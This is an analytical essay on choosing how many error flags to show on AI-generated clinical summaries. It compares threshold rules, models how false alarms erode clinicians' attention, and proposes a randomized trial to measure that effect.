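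A miss cap keeps the chance of a missed error below a set limit, however many flags that takes. CARE applies a 15% cap across many summaries, and applying it to this summary alone would require four flags. If only the three most doubtful sentences were flagged, the chance that at least one of the other two was wrong would be 23.5% (1 − 0.85 × 0.90). With a fourth flag, the chance that the one remaining sentence was wrong would be 10%.

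A cap on missed errors makes the most sense when a missed error could do serious harm and nobody will check the source later. Bedi and colleagues suggest a low cap for discharge medication plans and a higher one where a later reader still checks the record. They describe 15% as a moderate target for their tests, not as clinical advice.

A cap on missed cases doesn't limit the work it creates, so hospitals may not stick to it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department alert meant to catch 80% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An earlier alert had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The team therefore chose a cutoff that would avoid alert fatigue, and the new alert caught 76%.

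One rule flags a sentence if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm that fixing it would avoid, exceeds the burden of checking the sentence. If that burden is one-fifth of the harm from a typical error, the threshold is an error chance of 0.20, and three of the five sentences get flags. This rule works best when a hospital can roughly estimate both the harm and the burden.

*Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs* (Rogers, Boussina and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation of sepsis alerts to compare thresholds set to catch a fixed share of cases with thresholds set to minimize costs. The simulation assumed that a missed case cost 17 to 27 times as much as a false alarm. With the most accurate model, thresholds set to catch 80% of cases saved US Medicare up to $3.9 billion a year. A single cost-minimizing threshold saved up to $4.3 billion,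 and separate thresholds for 16 groups of diagnoses saved up to $4.6 billion. The dollar figures were scaled up from one hospital system's claims, so the ranking is more informative than the amounts.

Someone has to set the costs in a cost rule, and asking clinicians which threshold they prefer may not work. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), 207 people said how much they would pay to get a warning before deciding whether to spend $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss. They knew how often each warning would be wrong, yet overpaid for poor warnings and underpaid for good ones. When the danger was unlikely, they didn't lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of false alarms. Any given sentence in a summary is also unlikely to contain an error, so clinicians might agree to a threshold that produces more false flags than they expect.

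A flag limit fixes the number of flags and shows the most doubtful sentences first. With a limit of two, the sentences at 0.60 and 0.45 get flags. This rule suits a reader with a fixed amount of time, such as a pharmacist who can check 20 flags in an afternoon.

Hospitals already use limits like this for other predictions. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* tested models for identifying patients who might benefit from palliative care, and treated alerts for 5% to 20% of patients as a reasonable workload. Alerts for 10% would have meant about six a day. Only two of the models improved on usual care within that range. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), on low blood pressure during surgery, limited false alerts instead of all alerts. For each type of alert, the researchers chose the threshold that caught the most episodes while producing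 no more than 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50 false alerts an hour, with the option of switching the alert off.

Some hospitals send few alerts to win clinicians' support. *Detecting sepsis without alert fatigue* (Today's Hospitalist, 2016) describes a team at Yale-New Haven Hospital that at first accepted many missed cases in return for very high physician support for its alerts.

The main problem with limiting flags per summary is that the limit treats good and bad summaries alike. Suppose the two most doubtful sentences in another patient's summary have 0.05 and 0.02 chances of being wrong. A limit of two would mark both and leave the 0.30 sentence in the first summary unmarked. A daily limit across all summaries would avoid this, but the software would have to rank sentences before it had seen all the day's summaries.

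For the same summary, the miss cap therefore gives four flags, the cost rule gives three, and the flag limit gives two. As stated, none of these rules considers that adding a flag might make a clinician less likely to check the others.

### When false alarms reduce compliance

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because people may stop acting on warnings that are often wrong. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how this affects the best threshold for issuing a warning.

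In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, suppose that six villagers respond to each cry and each loses an hour of work worth $10, so the cost C is $60. If they ignore a cry when there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss L is $600. Under the cost rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds C ÷ L, or 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false even if he judged the chances perfectly, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

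Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate, q, which is the chance that people act on a warning. If the chance of the event is p, the expected cost is:

without a warning: p × L

with a warning: q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

A constant compliance rate does not change the best threshold. If people ignore half of all warnings, the benefit and cost of a warning both halve, so it is still worth giving when p exceeds C ÷ L. In the sepsis simulation, Rogers and colleagues varied physicians' compliance between runs but held it constant within each run, no matter how many alerts were false. The simulation could therefore show that better compliance saves money, but not whether a stricter threshold would improve compliance.

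The best threshold does change if compliance depends on it. In Roulston and Smith's simplest version, compliance equals the threshold t, so people act on 1% of warnings when the threshold is 1% and on 58% when it is 58%. Every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. If responding costs almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent is:

L × t × (1 − t²) ÷ 2

Here t is both the threshold and the compliance rate, and (1 − t²) ÷ 2 is the expected number of events per forecast that come with a warning. Raising the threshold increases compliance but leaves more events without a warning. The product of t and (1 − t²) ÷ 2 is largest when t is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. If people complied with every warning, the best threshold would be close to zero.

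That version assumes a very strong reaction to false alarms. Roulston and Smith also tried a milder one, in which the share of warnings people act on equals the threshold raised to the power 0.2. That share is about 40% at a 1% threshold and 79% at a 30% threshold. If responding costs 1% of the possible loss, the best threshold is about 30%, compared with 1% under the cost rule alone, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half.

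A higher threshold helps much less when users are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, because people then act only on near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. In that case, adjusting the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. The same could happen with summaries. In the five-sentence example, the highest chance of error is 0.60, so if clinicians checked only flags that were almost certain to be right, no threshold would help much and the hospital would need a better detector.

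The model shows that a threshold well above C ÷ L can be sensible, but its numbers should not guide a summary tool because Roulston and Smith chose the compliance curves for illustration and acknowledged that the true relationship was poorly understood. They also noted that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, so the best threshold could change over time. Later hospital models include similar feedback. *Individualized Dynamic Patient Monitoring Under Alarm Fatigue* describes how to set alarms for each patient when repeated false alarms reduce the response, and *To Catch a Killer* describes sepsis alerts that account for caregivers' compliance.

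### Showing the probability with the warning

Roulston and Smith preferred not to set a threshold. They argued that forecasters should publish probabilities and let users decide when to act, because a yes-or-no warning depends on assumptions about users' costs and tolerance for false alarms.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this idea with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some students saw the probability of the loss, others saw only a recommendation based on it, and the rest saw both or neither. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the probability exceeded 75%, so most students took the risk unless a forecast changed their minds.

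Students who saw only a recommendation to pay followed it 62% of the time. Those who saw only the probability paid in 88% of the rounds in which it was worthwhile, and those who saw both paid in 82%. The published estimates also imply that each wrong forecast a student had seen reduced their odds of following the next forecast that went against their usual choice by about 9% if they saw only a recommendation, and by about 5% if they could see the probability. A second experiment included an explanation of how the recommendations were calculated, but this did little to make up for not showing the probability.

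After a few false alarms, clinicians might therefore be more likely to keep paying attention to flags labelled "60% likely to be wrong" than to plain red marks. But the label would have to be accurate, and CARE's support scores are not tested probabilities. Labels of high and low confidence also made little difference to how accurate people thought a chatbot's answer was in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues. Bolton and Katok's students only had to use the forecast, and they were paid for using it well. Clinicians would still need some threshold, because a probability beside every sentence would be a lot to read.

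### Adding attention to the cost rule

Roulston and Smith's model links compliance to the accuracy of warnings. Attention may also depend on the number of flags. Suppose a clinician gives a single flag full attention, counted as 1, and each added flag multiplies the attention given to every flag by r. If r = 0.9, two flags each get 90% of full attention and three each get 81%.

The table applies this to the five illustrative sentences, starting with the most doubtful. The last three columns show the expected number of errors caught, which is the sum of the error chances multiplied by attention. For now, we assume that all errors are equally harmful and that checking takes no time or effort.

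| Flags shown | Sum of error chances | Errors caught, r = 0.7 | Errors caught, r = 0.9 | Errors caught, r = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.735 | 0.945 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.662 | 1.094 | 1.350 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.515 | 1.094 | 1.500 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.384 | 1.050 | 1.600 |

The best number of flags is two if r is 0.7, three or four if r is 0.9, and all five if extra flags do not affect attention. At r = 0.7, readers catch fewer errors when shown all five flags than when shown only the first.

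At r = 0.7, adding the third flag leaves the clinician worse off, even though the flag is reasonably accurate. It has a 30% chance of being right, about the same as CARE's flags on visit notes. With it, the clinician catches 0.147 more errors in the newly flagged sentence (0.30 × 0.49). But attention to the first two flags falls from 0.70 to 0.49, so the clinician catches 0.22 fewer errors there (1.05 × 0.21).

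A short calculation gives the general rule. Let S be the sum of the error chances already flagged and A the current level of attention, so the flags catch A × S errors. Adding a sentence with error chance p changes this to A × r × (S + p). The new flag helps only if r × (S + p) is greater than S, which means:

p > S × (1 − r) ÷ r

At r = 0.7, a second flag is worth adding only if the sentence's chance of error is above 0.26, so the software flags the sentence at 0.45. The threshold for a third flag is 0.45, so it doesn't flag the sentence at 0.30. At r = 0.9, the threshold for a fourth flag is 0.15, which equals the fourth sentence's chance of error, so three and four flags are equally good. The software can stop at the first sentence that fails this test, because the remaining sentences are even less likely to be wrong.

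The same rule can include the burden of checking. A flag's net benefit is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm avoided, minus the burden of a check. If B is the total net benefit of the flags already shown at full attention, the next flag is worth adding only if its own net benefit exceeds B × (1 − r) ÷ r. When r is 1, this threshold is zero, and the rule becomes the ordinary one of adding a flag whenever its net benefit is positive.

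If the time a clinician spends on each check counts as one-fifth of the harm from an error, the best number of flags in the example is three at r = 1 or r = 0.9 and two at r = 0.7. The range is narrower than before because counting that time already rules out flagging the two least doubtful sentences. A designer who accounts for clinicians' time therefore risks less by guessing r wrongly.

### How much attention an extra flag costs

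The value of 0.7 is only an analogy to the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, in which acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. Nobody has measured r for summary flags.

Clinicians' complaints are a poor substitute for measuring r. In the survey for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of physicians said the volume of alerts overwhelmed them, yet cutting the alerts did not significantly change what they prescribed. This is weak evidence that r is higher than the complaints suggest.

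Attention may not depend on the number of flags at all. Rayo (2015) argues that research on hospital alarms does not show that the total number of alarms directly causes poor responses. The factor most often linked to responses is informativeness, the share of alarms that convey a specific event and how dangerous it is. Laboratory results from Manzey and colleagues also suggest that accuracy matters.

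There can be a best number of flags even if attention depends only on their accuracy. Suppose clinicians match their response to the share of flags that are right, as most of the students in Bliss and colleagues' experiment did with alarms. Attention then equals the average error chance of the flagged sentences. In the example, one to five flags would catch 0.36, 0.55, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.51 errors, so three would be best. A detector that finds more real errors can safely show more flags if accuracy determines attention, but if the number of flags matters, each added flag reduces attention to the others even when it is accurate.

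### Unequal harms change the order

The example so far treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose the sentence with an error chance of 0.15 gives a warfarin dose, and an error there would do five times as much harm as one in any other sentence. Its expected harm is 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, so it moves from fourth place to first.

| Sentence | Error chance | Harm if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
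| Warfarin dose | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Most doubtful | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second most doubtful | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Third most doubtful | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Least doubtful | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

At r = 0.7, two flags are still best, but they should now go on the warfarin dose and the most doubtful sentence. This pair prevents 0.945 units of harm, compared with 0.735 for the original pair. If an error in the dose were ten times as harmful, a single flag on the dose would be best, even though that flag would be false 85% of the time.

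Weighting by harm therefore conflicts with keeping flags accurate. The average chance that a flag was right was 53% in the original pair and is 38% in the new pair. If clinicians respond to accuracy, some of the benefit will disappear as they learn that flags on doses are usually wrong. The flag could include the reason the sentence matters, so that a clinician who finds a correct dose sees the check as a sensible precaution. Whether this would work is unknown.

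### Why there is no universal number of flags

For any given r, the attention rule limits how many flags are worth showing. Because the most doubtful sentences come first, the next sentence's chance of error can't be higher than the average for those already flagged. Another flag is therefore worth adding only while the number already shown is below r ÷ (1 − r). The limit is three flags at r = 0.7, nine at r = 0.9 and 19 at r = 0.95, even if every flagged sentence is certain to contain an error.

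CARE put an average of 8.1 red flags on each discharge summary. That is far too many if r is 0.7 but may be fine if r is 0.9. Without a measured r, a designer can't use the ceiling to determine whether 8.1 flags is too many.

Even if r were known, the best number of flags would vary between summaries. In the example, r = 0.9 allows three or four flags, but a summary with nine equally doubtful sentences could justify nine, and one with no doubtful sentences needs none. The best number also depends on how harmful the errors are and how long the flags take to check. A link to the right passage makes checking faster, so it could justify more flags from the same detector.

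In the model, attention also resets with each new summary, which is probably unrealistic. At UCLA, physicians' responses to the depression alert varied more with the reminders they had seen over the previous 90 days than with those in the same visit. If flags work the same way, a marginal flag on today's summary could weaken the response to a serious one next week. In that case, the designer should set one threshold for a long run of summaries and let the number of flags vary between them.

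### A trial that would measure r

A trial should randomize clinicians to different flag densities and compare how they respond to the same kind of correct flag over several months. Comparing clinicians who happen to see many flags with those who see few would repeat the main weakness of the New York study. Manzey and colleagues set a useful precedent by randomizing people to five levels of alarm accuracy, but their more accurate alarms were also more frequent, so a trial of flags would need to vary number and accuracy separately.

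One way to separate the effect of the number of flags from the effect of their accuracy is to divide a detector's flags at random into two halves. All clinicians see the first half, the core flags. The first group sees only these, and the second group also sees the other half. Because the division is random, the flags have the same precision in both groups and differ only in number. A third group sees the core flags plus as many extra flags as the second group, but these come from just beyond the usual threshold and would be less accurate. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of number, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of accuracy.

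The main outcome would be how often clinicians fix the error before signing when a core flag is correct. Reviewers who don't know the clinician's group would decide which flags were correct. The groups would see different sentences because each clinician has different patients, but random assignment makes the core flags comparable. The software should also record whether the clinician opened the source, to distinguish clinicians who checked a flag and disagreed from those who ignored it. Bedi and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the next steps for CARE.

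Suppose clinicians who see few flags fix 60% of correctly flagged errors, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. They would need about 390 correct core flags in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall with the usual two-sided 5% significance test. If the second group saw two extra flags per summary, that fall would mean an r of about 0.91, since 0.60 × 0.91² is about 0.50.

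That calculation treats responses to flags as independent, but responses from the same clinician tend to be similar. If each clinician sees 20 correct flags and the correlation between their responses is 0.1, the sample must be 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1). Each group then needs about 1,100 correct flags, from roughly 56 clinicians. Collecting more flags from each clinician helps very little, since even with 100 each, the trial would need about 42 clinicians per group.

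Checking which flags were correct would be a large part of the work. If 28% of core flags were correct, as the calculation for CARE's visit notes suggests, reviewers would have to check about 3,900 flags per group. They would also find serious errors that clinicians had missed and would have to report them. Those reports could make the clinicians more careful, so the researchers should count them and handle them the same way in every group.

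Collecting 20 correct flags from each clinician might take only about a week, but fatigue could take much longer to appear. The researchers should therefore measure the response in the first month and again after at least six months, with a full sample each time. A difference in the first month would suggest that flags on the same page draw attention away from one another. A difference that appeared later and lasted would be closer to the fall from a baseline that Ray and colleagues propose as the sign of fatigue. At the end, the researchers could show every clinician only the core flags. If the second group's response recovered within days, the extra flags had probably been taking up time and attention. If it stayed low, those clinicians may have formed a habit of responding less.

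The trial should also count the errors that remain in the whole summary, because clinicians may treat unflagged sentences as checked.

A trial of this size could easily detect an r of 0.7, which would reduce the response from 60% to 29% with two extra flags. It would probably miss an r of 0.98, which would reduce the response only to 57.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 6,700 correct flags per group, even if every response were independent. In a short summary, this loss hardly matters, and all five flags in the example would still be worth showing. But in a discharge record with 236 omission flags, an r of 0.98 would leave each flag with less than 1% of full attention.
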